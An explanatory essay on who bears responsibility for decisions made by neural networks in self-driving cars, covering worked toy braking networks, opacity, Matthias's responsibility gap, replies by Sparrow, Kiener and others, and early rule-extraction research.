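# Who is responsible for a neural network's decisions, and why its numbers are hard to read as reasons

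## What a neural network computes, and what responsibility requires

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. Programmers use such networks to recognise faces, translate text and steer cars. In a car, the input numbers come from cameras and other sensors, and the output numbers set a path or the positions of the steering and brakes. The network calculates its output using a very large table of other numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights from examples, and no engineer writes them, which makes it hard to put into words why the car braked or did not. When someone is hurt, the injured person, the police and the courts want to know that reason and who should answer for the harm: the person in the driving seat, the company that built the car, the engineers who trained the network, or possibly no one.

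Someone might still deserve blame for a neural network's decision even if no one can explain it. That depends on what exactly people don't know about the network, and on how much a person has to know before others may hold her responsible.

### Units and weights

The working part of a network is the unit, a small calculation that yields a single number, its activation. Units stand in layers. Input units hold the raw data (the brightness of each point in a camera image, say), output units give the result, and hidden units lie in between. Every connection between two units has a weight, a number that fixes how strongly one affects the other. Activation passes through the layers in order, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes: each hidden unit works out its own value from the values that reach it and sends the result on. In symbols, a unit with incoming activations x₁ … xₙ and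 weights w₁ … wₙ has the activation

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

where f is some simple function. The crudest choice is a threshold: the unit gives 1 if the sum exceeds a fixed value and 0 otherwise. A positive weight pushes the receiving unit up and a negative weight holds it down. Nothing else happens in a basic network, however large.

A programmer might write the rule "if pedestrian ahead, brake", which names a thing in the world and an action. Someone who has never seen the rest of the program can judge whether the rule is sensible and, after a crash, whether the car followed it. A network that does the same job contains a table of millions of numbers or more, such as 0.95, 0.55 and 0.90, and no row is labeled "pedestrian". *The Integration of Connectionism and First-Order Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler, 2004) describes this mismatch mathematically.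 Logic is symbolic and therefore discrete, while standard networks work on real numbers, which vary continuously. An activation can therefore be 0.62, whereas a rule either applies or does not.

### Six objects on three units

A network can get the right answer with nothing in it that represents the right reason. An invented example small enough to check by hand shows this. Suppose three hidden units feed a single output unit, the brake. All three weights into the brake are 1 and its threshold is 1.5, so the car brakes when the three activations sum to more than 1.5. Six things can appear on the road.

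| Object | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum | Does the car brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Cyclist | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Lorry | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | Yes |
| Plastic bag | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | No |
| Leaves | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 | No |
| Shadow | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | No |

The car brakes only for pedestrians, cyclists and lorries, as it should, but no hidden unit stands for any single kind of object. Unit 1 is high for pedestrians, lorries and plastic bags, unit 2 for cyclists, lorries and leaves, and unit 3 for pedestrians, cyclists and shadows. No unit stands for "hazard" either, since each is high for two things the car must not hit and one it can safely drive through. Only the sum of the three units separates the hazards from the harmless things.

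Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, define a code of this sort as one in which each thing is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in representing many things. They contrast it with a local representation, which gives every thing a unit of its own and is easier to read because the wiring mirrors the knowledge. (Large networks crowd many more properties into a layer than it has units, which researchers call superposition.)

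In a distributed code, a single weight rarely serves only one purpose. Suppose an engineer wants a wider margin against braking for shadows and lowers the weight on unit 3 from 1 to 0.6. The shadow's sum falls from 1.0 to 0.68, as she intended. But the sums for the pedestrian and the cyclist also fall, from 1.8 to 1.48, and the car no longer brakes for either, though it still brakes for the lorry. Hinton and colleagues make the general point about memory that each connection helps to store many patterns, so no one can point to the place where the network stores a particular item.

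Training sets the weights by correcting mistakes. Suppose the same hidden units start with weights of 0.5 into the brake. When a pedestrian appears, the sum is 0.9 and the car fails to brake, so the procedure raises each weight by half its unit's activation, giving 0.95, 0.55 and 0.90. A cyclist then produces a sum of 1.31, which is still too low, and the same correction gives 1.00, 1.00 and 1.30. With these weights the car handles all six objects correctly. If training starts again at 0.5 with the lorry first and the pedestrian second, two corrections give weights of 1.40, 1.00 and 0.95, and the car also handles all six correctly. Real training uses calculus to work out which way to move each weight, adjusts the hidden units as well, and uses far more examples, but it too reduces error through small corrections.

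The last weight is 1.30 in one network and 0.95 in the other only because the examples came in a different order, not because of any fact about roads. The networks are not equivalent, and they can disagree when both receive something new. For the activations 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, perhaps from a dark shadow with a few leaves in it, the sum in the first network is 1.57 and the car brakes. In the second it is about 1.30 and the car drives on. Both networks had given six correct answers out of six, so their scores did not reveal this difference.

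The rule "brake when at least two of the three units are high" is a true and useful description of the original table, but it is about units, and a person who asks why the car stopped wants to hear about the road. To translate the rule, someone would have to name what unit 1 detects, and ordinary language has no word for what pedestrians, lorries and plastic bags share. Bader and colleagues report that standard training normally produces distributed representations, which they call "very difficult to interpret in a symbolic manner". Hinton and colleagues were wary even of networks whose connections a person has set by hand. The builder thinks she understands the result because she put in all the knowledge, but her understanding "can often be illusory" when the result depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences.

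But they treated distributed representations as one way of implementing more abstract schemes, with the abstract description holding approximately, so networks and symbols need not exclude each other. A symbolic reading, which describes a network in named concepts and explicit rules, might therefore be roughly right. Its accuracy matters when someone wants to use it as evidence about a particular crash.

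### Four kinds of not knowing

People who complain that nobody knows what a network is doing may mean at least four things: that the company keeps the weights to itself (secrecy), that no one can understand the weights (opacity), that no one can predict what the network will do next, or that no one can stop it. Any one of these problems can harm a person without the others, and they call for different remedies.

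Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate concealment by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and machine learning itself, including the scale at which it operates. A court order can end concealment, and an expert witness can make up for a judge's technical illiteracy. The third kind of opacity remains even after the expert has read every weight, because she lacks a translation of the numbers into reasons. Every weight in the three-unit network is known, for example, but there is still no name for what unit 1 computes.

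Predicting a network's decisions is different from understanding them. A basic neural network does arithmetic that always gives the same output for the same input. Anyone who has the weights and a recording of the exact input can therefore rerun a past decision and get the same result without understanding it. But no one can try every possible input beforehand, which is why the two trained networks above could pass the same six tests and give different outputs on a new input. It is often easier to predict results across many cases than in a single case. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has reported fewer crashes per million miles each year since 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). That record supports a forecast of the fleet's crash rate next year, but it doesn't explain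 why a particular car braked at a particular corner.

Finally, control requires little understanding. A driver with her foot over the brake pedal can control a car without understanding its software, provided she has time to react. An engineer who understood every weight in the network could do nothing in the last half second before an impact, but he could have acted earlier by testing the car longer, limiting its speed, or refusing to release it. One of the main disputes is whether this earlier control is enough for responsibility.

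### Modular and end-to-end driving systems

How much opacity matters in a car depends partly on where its networks sit. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the modular driving system, the dominant design for more than two decades, as a sequence of separate parts. Perception detects and classifies the objects around the car and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds. Planning produces a trajectory for the car to follow, and control turns that into steering, throttle and braking. Any of these parts may contain a network as unreadable as the three-unit one, but the information passed between them is labelled, for example as a cyclist moving at a certain speed. An end-to-end driving system uses a single trained network to turn sensor data into a path or control command, and the numbers in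 the middle need not correspond to anything with a name.

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write that a modular design's failures are relatively easy to interpret. But they consider its interfaces brittle, because a planner that receives only a simplified summary loses whatever the summary left out. Tesla moved away from the modular design in 2024, when it replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with one network, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said at a conference that the modular approach had been "so much easier to debug", but that writing human values into code had turned out to be very difficult (Understanding AI, *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*).

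However, the label "end-to-end" is now used broadly. Guan and colleagues point out that many systems described this way keep structured representations in the middle, such as maps of occupied space, and that the phrase mostly signals training aimed at the final driving behaviour. By that standard, Waymo's driver is end-to-end too. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that the company trains as a whole but that also produces explicit objects and road elements, which a separate layer uses to check each trajectory. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns that purely end-to-end systems risk "black box failures". Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, since rivals promote the simpler design, but Elluswamy's remark about debugging also supports the warning.

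Both designs are on public roads in late 2026. Waymo's hybrid runs without a driver in 15 American cities, according to the Los Angeles Times, while the more purely end-to-end systems mostly have a human supervisor. The British company Wayve launched robotaxis in London in September with a supervisor behind the wheel, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*. Tesla, however, runs a few driverless cars for paying customers in Austin, as The Information reported in *In London, Wayve Launched Its Own Robotaxi*.

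### The control and knowledge conditions

Philosophers usually require two conditions before they praise or blame a person for an action. The control condition is that she acted freely and could influence what happened. The knowledge (or epistemic) condition is that she knew, or should have known, enough about what she was doing. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, traces both to Aristotle, who held that an action must originate in the agent and that the agent must not be ignorant of what he is doing. Coeckelbergh assumes that only human beings can meet these conditions, an assumption also found in most law. A car doesn't act freely and isn't aware of anything, so if anyone is responsible for what it does, it is a person who made, sold or used it.

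The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with an accident in a fitness centre. John presses a button on the wall, which starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he did not know what he was doing, and blame seems inappropriate. But if John works there and never bothered to read a conspicuous warning sign above the button, his ignorance is his own fault, and most philosophers hold that such ignorance excuses him only partly or not at all.

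They disagree about how much John has to foresee. Some require him to have thought that Mary might break her arm, while others require only that he thought someone might get hurt. Any competent engineer can foresee that a driving network trained on examples will sometimes miss a cyclist, but no engineer can foresee that particular weights will make a car fail to brake for a particular cyclist on a particular evening. The network's opacity therefore excuses very little if general foresight is enough, but it may excuse nearly everyone if foresight has to be specific.

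In 1997, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman gave an argument that would excuse even more people. John is to blame for his ignorance only if he is to blame for skipping the sign. But he is to blame for skipping the sign only if he realised at the time that this was wrong and might leave him ignorant of something important. If he did not, we have to look for an earlier lapse, and the same requirement applies to that lapse. No one is blameworthy unless we eventually find someone who knowingly did wrong. Applied to a car maker, the argument would excuse engineers who never thought of testing at night. Critics take results like this as a reason to reject the requirement of conscious awareness. A babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy, even though she was not thinking of the danger at the time.

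Coeckelbergh points out that a person can be ignorant of the instrument he is using, an item on Aristotle's list that later writers often skip. He argues that someone who lets a black box drive for her does not know her instrument well enough and so, in a sense, does not know what she is doing. This seems right about a user who has no idea when the system fails. It is less convincing as a demand to understand the mechanism, because few drivers could explain anti-lock brakes and no one thinks worse of them for it. A driver mainly needs to know how far she can rely on her instrument, and she could learn that from honest test results even if the weights remained opaque.

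Control is also difficult to establish, because in a modern car it is divided among many people. Coeckelbergh lists developers, suppliers of data, manufacturers, operators and maintenance staff, who act at different times and often do not know of one another. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Saying that these people share responsibility does not settle how much each of them bears. There may also be no time for anyone to intervene. If no one had enough control, no one can fairly be held responsible for the harm, a situation that the philosopher Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap.

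### Blame, explanation and liability

Even when both conditions are clear, the question "who is responsible?" can mean different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* begins by distinguishing causing a harm from being accountable for it. John caused Mary's fall regardless of what he believed about the button. Moral blame is a judgement on a person for what she did, and it requires both control and knowledge.

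People can owe an explanation even when they are not to blame. Coeckelbergh calls this duty answerability, and argues that people who build or use a system owe reasons to those it affects. If a car kills someone, the family may ask the company what happened and deserve a proper reply, even if no one at the company did anything wrong. On his account the duty falls on the humans, and a technical explanation of the network matters in so far as it helps them give those reasons. He does not ask for complete transparency. When people explain things to one another, they pick out what the listener needs to know and leave out most of the causal chain, and he doubts that anyone should expect more from the makers of AI than from everyone else. The explanation a family needs might therefore be much less detailed than a translation of the weights. It would still have to be true, and a company that cannot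 tell why its car failed to brake will struggle to be sure that its explanation is correct.

Liability is a legal duty to pay or to undergo punishment. Criminal liability usually requires some fault, but the duty to pay often does not. In many countries, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective products even if it took all reasonable care. Someone may also behave badly in a way that no statute covers. A legislature can decide in advance who will pay when a driverless car hits a cyclist, and can even choose a party who neither controlled the car nor knew anything about its network, but it cannot decide who deserves the blame.

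## Andreas Matthias's argument that learning machines leave no one responsible

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), a paper about machines that learn. Matthias argued that the people who make or run such a machine cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do, so it is unfair to hold them responsible for its actions. In his view, society can either stop using learning machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that no one is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

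Matthias's examples include a lift and a robot dog but no driverless car, though his argument easily extends to one. If he is right, a company whose car failed to brake for a cyclist could truthfully tell her family that no one is to blame.

### The operating manual

Matthias starts from the control condition, which he takes to include the knowledge condition. On his account, a person has control only if she knows the relevant facts and can choose among alternatives. He mostly discusses moral blame and legal liability together. This makes his conclusion look more alarming than it is, because liability does not always require control.

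With an ordinary machine, it is usually clear who is responsible. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine does what its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does something else, because it then has a flaw. The manufacturer passes control to the operator through the operating manual, from which she learns how the machine will respond to whatever she does. Matthias points out that simple objects have an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, since everybody knows what candles do. But if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, since candles don't normally explode.

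Matthias accepts that occasional accidents will be no one's fault, because society shares the cost through taxes and insurance. He imagines a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. He says no one is at fault in this case, but he worries that learning machines will make such accidents common.

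No one can write a reliable manual for a machine that changes its own rules while it works. To show this, Matthias gives the Mars vehicle a program that learns. The vehicle stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, each with an estimate of how easy the crossing was, and steers around ground that looks difficult. If it still falls into a hole, the operator can say she gave no command, and the programmer can say the algorithm was sound and the vehicle acted on experience it gathered on Mars. Matthias then describes an office tower's lift that adapts to the traffic in the building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times approach the best possible in the long run, but it could not have predicted this wait.

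Another program looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, in rural areas that have no senior pathologist. Its programmers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also meant more false alarms, and it misdiagnoses a healthy patient as ill. Finally, Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that changes its gait to save its battery. It learns to gallop and runs into a small child. In all these cases, he suggests, the people involved may have a fair excuse.

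### From coder to "creator of software organisms"

Matthias traces the loss of control through the history of programming. A traditional programmer, whom he calls a coder, writes every instruction herself. She can explain how the program works, other people can check her explanation, and any error is hers.

The programmer of an expert system gives up some of this control. She writes facts and rules, for example about motor faults, and lets the software search for conclusions in an order she may not know. But the rules remain in the machine as explicit symbols, so anyone can read them and correct any that are wrong.

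A neural network replaces the symbols with a matrix of weights, possibly a very large one, that "cannot be interpreted directly any more". Engineers can test the network on examples and watch its output, but they can't look up what it has learned. Matthias thinks it matters even more that they can't see what it has *not* learned. Someone who reads through the rules of an expert system for driving might notice that none of them covers cyclists at night. With a network, she would find this gap only if she thought to test it on cyclists at night.

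Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, can also remove the distinction between training and use. A lift that learns this way tries out new behaviour on real passengers, so its designer cannot get rid of all errors without stopping it from learning. In genetic programming, software breeds other programs by variation and selection, and the engineer receives code that a machine has written. Autonomous agents also act where their maker cannot observe them, so she may learn of a fault too late to intervene. With these techniques, the coder becomes a "creator of software organisms", and much of her former control passes to the environment in which the machine learns.

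Matthias's history starts from too optimistic a view of traditional software. He writes that its errors can always be found and fixed, but Coeckelbergh notes that developers may not fully understand ordinary code either, because much of it is old and the people who wrote it can no longer be traced. The contrast between rules and weights is still real, and Coeckelbergh draws it too. Matthias writes that no one can interpret the weights *directly*, which leaves room for indirect methods such as rule extraction.

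### Unreadable weights or learning in use?

Matthias argues that the maker of a network loses control mainly because the weights are unreadable and because the machine goes on learning after the sale. Both are true of the lift, but a machine can have one property without the other.

| | Fixed after release | Keeps learning in use |
|---|---|---|
| **People can read what it has learned** | Expert system for motor faults | Mars vehicle |
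| **People cannot read it** | Cancer detector | Lift |

The Mars vehicle stores what it has learned as pictures, each with an estimate of difficulty, so an engineer on Earth could read them fairly easily and correct a bad estimate. But the vehicle may reach the hole before she checks the relevant picture. The same can happen with expert systems. Matthias mentions that some of them learn by adding rules to their own database, and even readable rules prevent a harmful surprise only if someone reads them before the system acts on them.

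The cancer detector has the opposite combination. No one can read its weights, but nothing in Matthias's description suggests that it learns in use, so its error rates should stay close to those found in testing if new patients resemble the old ones. Matthias excuses the programmer because he did the best he could and everyone knew the machine's limits, not because the weights were unreadable. A programmer whose readable rules produced the same false alarms would have the same excuse.

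Matthias's strongest examples therefore depend mostly on the machine continuing to learn while in use. This learning can make even a careful test go out of date. He says that no one can fully check what a reinforcement learning system has stored, even indirectly, because it is always changing.

Driving networks generally do not learn on the road. Companies such as Waymo and Tesla collect recordings from their fleets, train new versions on their own computers, and send the finished network to the cars as a software release. Between releases the weights stay the same. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) describes vehicles whose performance is "potentially re-designed by the second" as new data come in, but the weights of the driving networks now in use do not change this way. The fleet learns in steps, and an owner may find that her car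 behaves differently after an update, but the company decides when to send the update and can test the new version first.

Today's driving networks are thus more like the cancer detector than the lift. For them, Matthias has to rely on the claim about symbols. No one can read the weights, so no one can predict the particular failure, and therefore no one has enough control to be responsible. The last step holds only if responsibility requires foreseeing the particular failure, and it may be enough to foresee that the network will sometimes fail.

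### The decision to accept a risk

Matthias acknowledges in a footnote that a manufacturer can predict its machines' behaviour statistically, for example that 97% of lifts will run within 1% of their best performance. But he writes that this does not guarantee against errors, and therefore does not usefully answer the question of responsibility.

But people don't usually demand a guarantee before they hold someone responsible. A company that makes ordinary brakes knows only how often they fail, yet it can still be held responsible when they do. Suppose tests show that a driverless car fails to detect one cyclist in 100,000 by day and one in 500 at night, and the company releases it for night driving anyway. No one there could have said which cyclists the car would hit, but the test results show that they knew it would hit some when they released it.

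*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, makes a similar point with the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car at that moment, but she is responsible because she knew a seizure was possible and chose to drive. An officer who gives a weapon to a child soldier is likewise responsible if the child kills civilians. According to the chapter, the kinds of accident a driverless car can have are just as foreseeable, even though their time and place are not. The chapter concedes that there may be a responsibility gap if no one could have foreseen the consequences.

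This seems to me to be the best reply to Matthias's demand for control... 

The chapter is less convincing about who the responsible person is. It names the car's occupant as the most obvious culprit, but a robotaxi passenger knows far less about the risk than the company does and has no say in how the car drives. Also, the driver in the epilepsy case is to blame only because the risk was too high. If her doctor had cleared her to drive after ten years without a seizure, few people would blame her. Similarly, if a company tested its car thoroughly and found it much safer than human drivers, and the car then crashed, the company took a risk but perhaps no one there did anything wrong.

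The philosophers Simpson and Müller accept this result. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, they argue that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that no one is culpable. It can do the same with learning machines if it keeps failures as rare as the technology allows and minimises the risk to each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes what it has to prove. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but no one has settled what it means for a learning system. This is a good reason to doubt that the old rules are enough, but it doesn't show that the gap is permanent, because regulators and engineers can write new standards.

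In another footnote, Matthias allows that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such lifts without a proper warning. He sets this aside as a different point, partly because there may be no safer system to sell. For self-driving cars it is close to the main point, because a company can limit its cars to certain streets or speeds, or wait another year, while people go on driving themselves. Matthias's claim that society cannot do without learning machines is more plausible for sixteen lifts in a 90-floor tower than for a self-driving taxi.

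### Deaths that someone must answer for

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that armies should not use autonomous weapons, however useful, if no one can be responsible for the deaths they cause. He imagines such a weapon deliberately bombing soldiers who have laid down their arms. He considers putting the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine itself on trial, and concludes that none of them would be a satisfactory choice. Yet he holds that a war is just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. An army that ignores this, he argues, treats its enemies like vermin and denies their relatives an answer about who killed them and why. Sparrow accepts that accidents without a culprit happen in any war, but he objects to using a weapon that typically causes them.

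Sparrow's weapon is far more independent than a car, because it forms and revises something like beliefs and values and bombs the soldiers for reasons of its own. Sparrow says that existing "fire and forget" weapons, which follow a target without further orders, raise no ethical questions beyond those raised by other long-range weapons. A network that turns camera images into a path for the next few seconds is more like these existing weapons than the one he imagines. His argument therefore gives little support to the claim that today's cars create a responsibility gap, although the relatives of a cyclist killed by a car have just as much reason to want to know who is responsible.

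Two replies to Sparrow look for a responsible person inside the army. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks to the military chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the robots do. A car company could appoint an executive in the same way. She would have a strong motive to insist on good testing, and the public would know whom to ask. But if she did everything right and the car still hit someone, she would owe the family a great deal without deserving blame, because a person cannot become guilty by signing a document.

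### People are opaque too

Matthias observes that no one can look into another person's head. People use examinations and psychological tests to infer from someone's behaviour what she knows and intends, much as engineers do with a network. Some philosophers therefore accuse critics of neural networks of a double standard. A judge may refuse parole out of racial bias and later give more respectable reasons, and no one can inspect her brain to discover the bias.

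Berber and Srećković (2023), in *When something goes wrong*, reply that when a human makes a decision, it is at least clear that this person is responsible for it. They are right, but their reply also weakens Matthias's argument. If human drivers are opaque and still responsible, opacity alone cannot create the gap. The problem is that a car, unlike a driver, cannot take the blame. The philosopher Vera Hoffmann-Kolss makes the same point about current autonomous systems in the University of Bern's *Who is responsible when an AI drone crashes?* (2026).

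If the car cannot be held responsible, someone else has to be, as an owner is for a dog. An owner who knows that her dog bites and lets it off the lead in a playground is responsible for the next bite, even though no one can read a dog's brain and the dog keeps learning all its life.

### Companies and their employees

In a car company, no single employee is in the position of the dog's owner. One team collects the data, another trains the network, and managers decide on the release. Matthias's programmer might truthfully say he controlled very little of this. But the company as a whole decided how much to test and where the cars would drive, so it had control that no single employee had.

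Philosophers disagree about whether a company can deserve moral blame. Coeckelbergh notes that "collective responsibility" can mean that each of several people bears some responsibility or that the organisation itself does, and he considers the second idea far more controversial. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap reduces to these older problems of many hands and collective agency, which would make the gap Matthias described a new example of them.

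A group can create a responsibility gap without any neural network. In an invented example, three managers have to decide whether a car is ready. By the company's rules, it is ready if a majority approves the sensors and a majority approves the software. Ana approves both, Ben approves only the sensors, and Cleo approves only the software. Each part passes two to one, so the company releases the car, although two of the three managers thought it was not ready. After a crash, Ben can say that he voted against the software, Cleo that she voted against the sensors, and Ana that her vote alone could not have released the car.

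*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), a paper on group decisions, reports a theorem by Braham and van Hees about procedures of this kind. Any procedure that never leaves a gap and never fragments responsibility must be a dictatorship, in which one member determines the decision. Responsibility is fragmented, roughly, when different members answer for different parts of the outcome. Most companies accept some fragmentation. But the theorem suggests that the way a company makes decisions can cause a gap, even if its software consists entirely of readable rules.

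Recent writing about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, often treats these problems as one. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) observes that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over an agent, which makes it hard to blame any single person. That is a weaker claim than Matthias's, since several people may still be to blame. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) asks what happens when a harmful AI has no identifiable human owner.

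### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has used the word "responsibility" too loosely. They distinguish four gaps in responsibility, which can occur separately and without a machine that learns.

The *culpability gap*, the one Matthias had in mind, arises when something goes wrong and no one deserves blame because no one could reasonably have predicted or prevented it. A *moral accountability gap* arises when people can no longer explain their own actions to others, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient why the software led her to a diagnosis. A *public accountability gap* arises when officials cannot explain their decisions to citizens, as they have a duty to do. For example, a city that used a private company's network to decide which streets driverless cars may enter might be unable to give residents a reason. An *active responsibility gap* arises when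 the people who build or use a system do not see their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it, as with an engineer who thinks only about making a driverless car drive more smoothly.

Unreadable weights contribute most directly to the moral accountability gap. They have little to do with the engineer who ignores safety, and a better view inside the network would not make him more careful. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore warn against expecting either a technical tool or new liability laws to solve the whole problem. They propose "meaningful human control", which means designing the whole system of people and machines so that it responds to human reasons and suits what the people in it can actually do. The aim is attractive, but they only sketch how to reach it.

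They also label Matthias a "fatalist", someone who thinks the gap is new and intractable. The label fits only in part, because he thought traditional ideas of responsibility could not close the gap but ended by calling for a way to deal with it in moral practice and legislation. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) still uses the opposition between fatalists and "deflationists", such as Simpson and Müller, to describe the positions in the field.

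### Too many responsible people

Contrary to Matthias, Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that when AI causes harm, too many people are responsible rather than too few.

Kiener begins with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. No one should blame the driver, but it would be appalling if he shrugged and said that the accident had nothing to do with him. The parents may ask him what happened, and he owes them a reply. Kiener calls this *strict moral answerability*. A person is answerable for a harm, even if she did nothing wrong, when she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that type.

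Kiener then applies the idea to a self-driving car. Carol has designed its software to speed the car up when the sensors detect a clear road, but the software occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip poorly on wet roads. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan both contributed and had a duty to guard against accidents, so both are answerable. The same may be true of testers, interface designers, safety consultants and regulators. This creates a practical dilemma, because a victim cannot call all of them to account, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

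Kiener's account explains well why "the network did it" is a poor reply to a grieving family, but it does not show that anyone is to blame, and blame was Matthias's main concern. Kiener answers that blame may still follow if an inquiry finds fault. If it finds none, he asks what blame would add once people have a fair system for demanding answers. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci offer one reason to want blame, which is that people who can always avoid it have less incentive to prevent harm. The Cambridge chapter questions whether this requires punishment, since a programmer can sometimes correct the fault without anyone being punished. That may work for a company that already wants to correct its faults, but it is less reassuring when a company saves money by leaving them in.

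Part of this disagreement is about what responsibility is. Matthias opened his paper by defining a responsible person as either someone who can explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or someone who is a proper target of reactions such as resentment and gratitude. Kiener builds on something close to the first definition, whereas people who want someone to blame have the second in mind. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, suggest that how much these reactions matter is one of the key open questions, and that it is much older than AI. Philosophers are unlikely to settle it soon. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) finds that no proposed solution to the moral gap has won enough consensus to count as resolving it.

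### Finding the person at fault

An answer in Kiener's sense can be very short. The lorry driver may only need to say, "I did my best, but I failed." But if forty employees of a car company say this to a cyclist's family, the family still doesn't know why the car failed to brake. Coeckelbergh expects more from an answer. He suggests asking people affected by AI what kind of explanation they need, and he questions whether society should allow automation so fast that it is always too late to ask why.

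Berber and Srećković describe several obstacles to holding a person responsible for a harmful decision. Someone must first notice that the decision was wrong, which is difficult when a system makes more decisions than people can review. Investigators then have to find the source of the error in the model or the data and judge whether anyone could have predicted it. If someone could have, they still have to work out which of the many people involved it was. The developers may know little about the field in which others use their system, while the users know little about machine learning. Even if investigators identify the responsible person, there may be no procedure for making that person bear the consequences.

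Berber and Srećković add that many learning systems are unpredictable because they can give different outputs for the same input. As an example, they say that the order of the training data affects the result, as it did for the two small braking networks. But training order explains why one trained network differs from another, and investigators can often still replay a crash on the network that was in the car.

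Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist at night. Perhaps the training data contained too few cyclists in the dark, and an engineer was careless not to notice. Or perhaps an odd reflection confused the network in a way that no one could have anticipated, in which case there may be no one to blame. With an expert system, investigators could look up the rule that the car followed. With a network, they have to replay the recording many times, removing the reflection or brightening the cyclist, to see when the car brakes. This takes a lot of work and may not rule out either explanation.

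*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares such cases to a man stepping in chewing gum on a walk. Whoever dropped it deserves a reprimand, but the man will never find out who it was. In a true responsibility gap, there is no culprit to find. When a driving network stays fixed between releases, its unreadable weights mostly cause the chewing-gum problem. A careless engineer may go undetected, or an innocent one may remain under suspicion.

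Good records would help in both cases. Coeckelbergh stresses that investigators need to trace who did what and when, and to look at "many things" as well as many hands, because a faulty sensor or a bad connection between parts may have caused the crash. A company can record who chose the training data, which tests the car failed and who approved the release, even if no one can read the network.

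## Attempts to translate trained networks into rules

Since the late 1980s, researchers have tried to turn trained networks into lists of if-then rules, which they call rule extraction. With such a list, an investigator who wants to know why a car did not brake could look up the rule that applied, as she would in an expert system. Researchers have had fair success with small networks whose inputs already have names, such as medical measurements, but much less with the hidden layers of networks that recognise images, which are the kind a car relies on.

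*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers that propose extraction methods. The earliest appeared in 1988, and many more followed in the 1990s. Interest then declined for years before it recovered. Most of the methods suit shallow networks, which have few hidden layers.

### Smolensky against Fodor and Pylyshyn

While some researchers were writing the first extraction methods, others debated whether an exact translation is possible. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (the study of the mind using neural networks), Smolensky (1988) argued that rules in ordinary concepts can only approximate what a network does. He was writing about people, and suggested that their skill and intuition work like a network.

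On his account, a concept such as "cyclist" has a distributed representation, in which each unit stands for a finer detail that has no everyday name. One network he mentions learned the past tenses of English verbs and represented the word "go" as a large pattern over details such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Exact laws hold for the units, but anyone who describes the same network in everyday concepts will generally have to leave something out, speak loosely or accept some errors. For example, "the car brakes for pedestrians" leaves out everything else it brakes for, "the car is careful near schools" is loose, and "the car brakes for anything taller than a metre" might be true 19 times out of 20.

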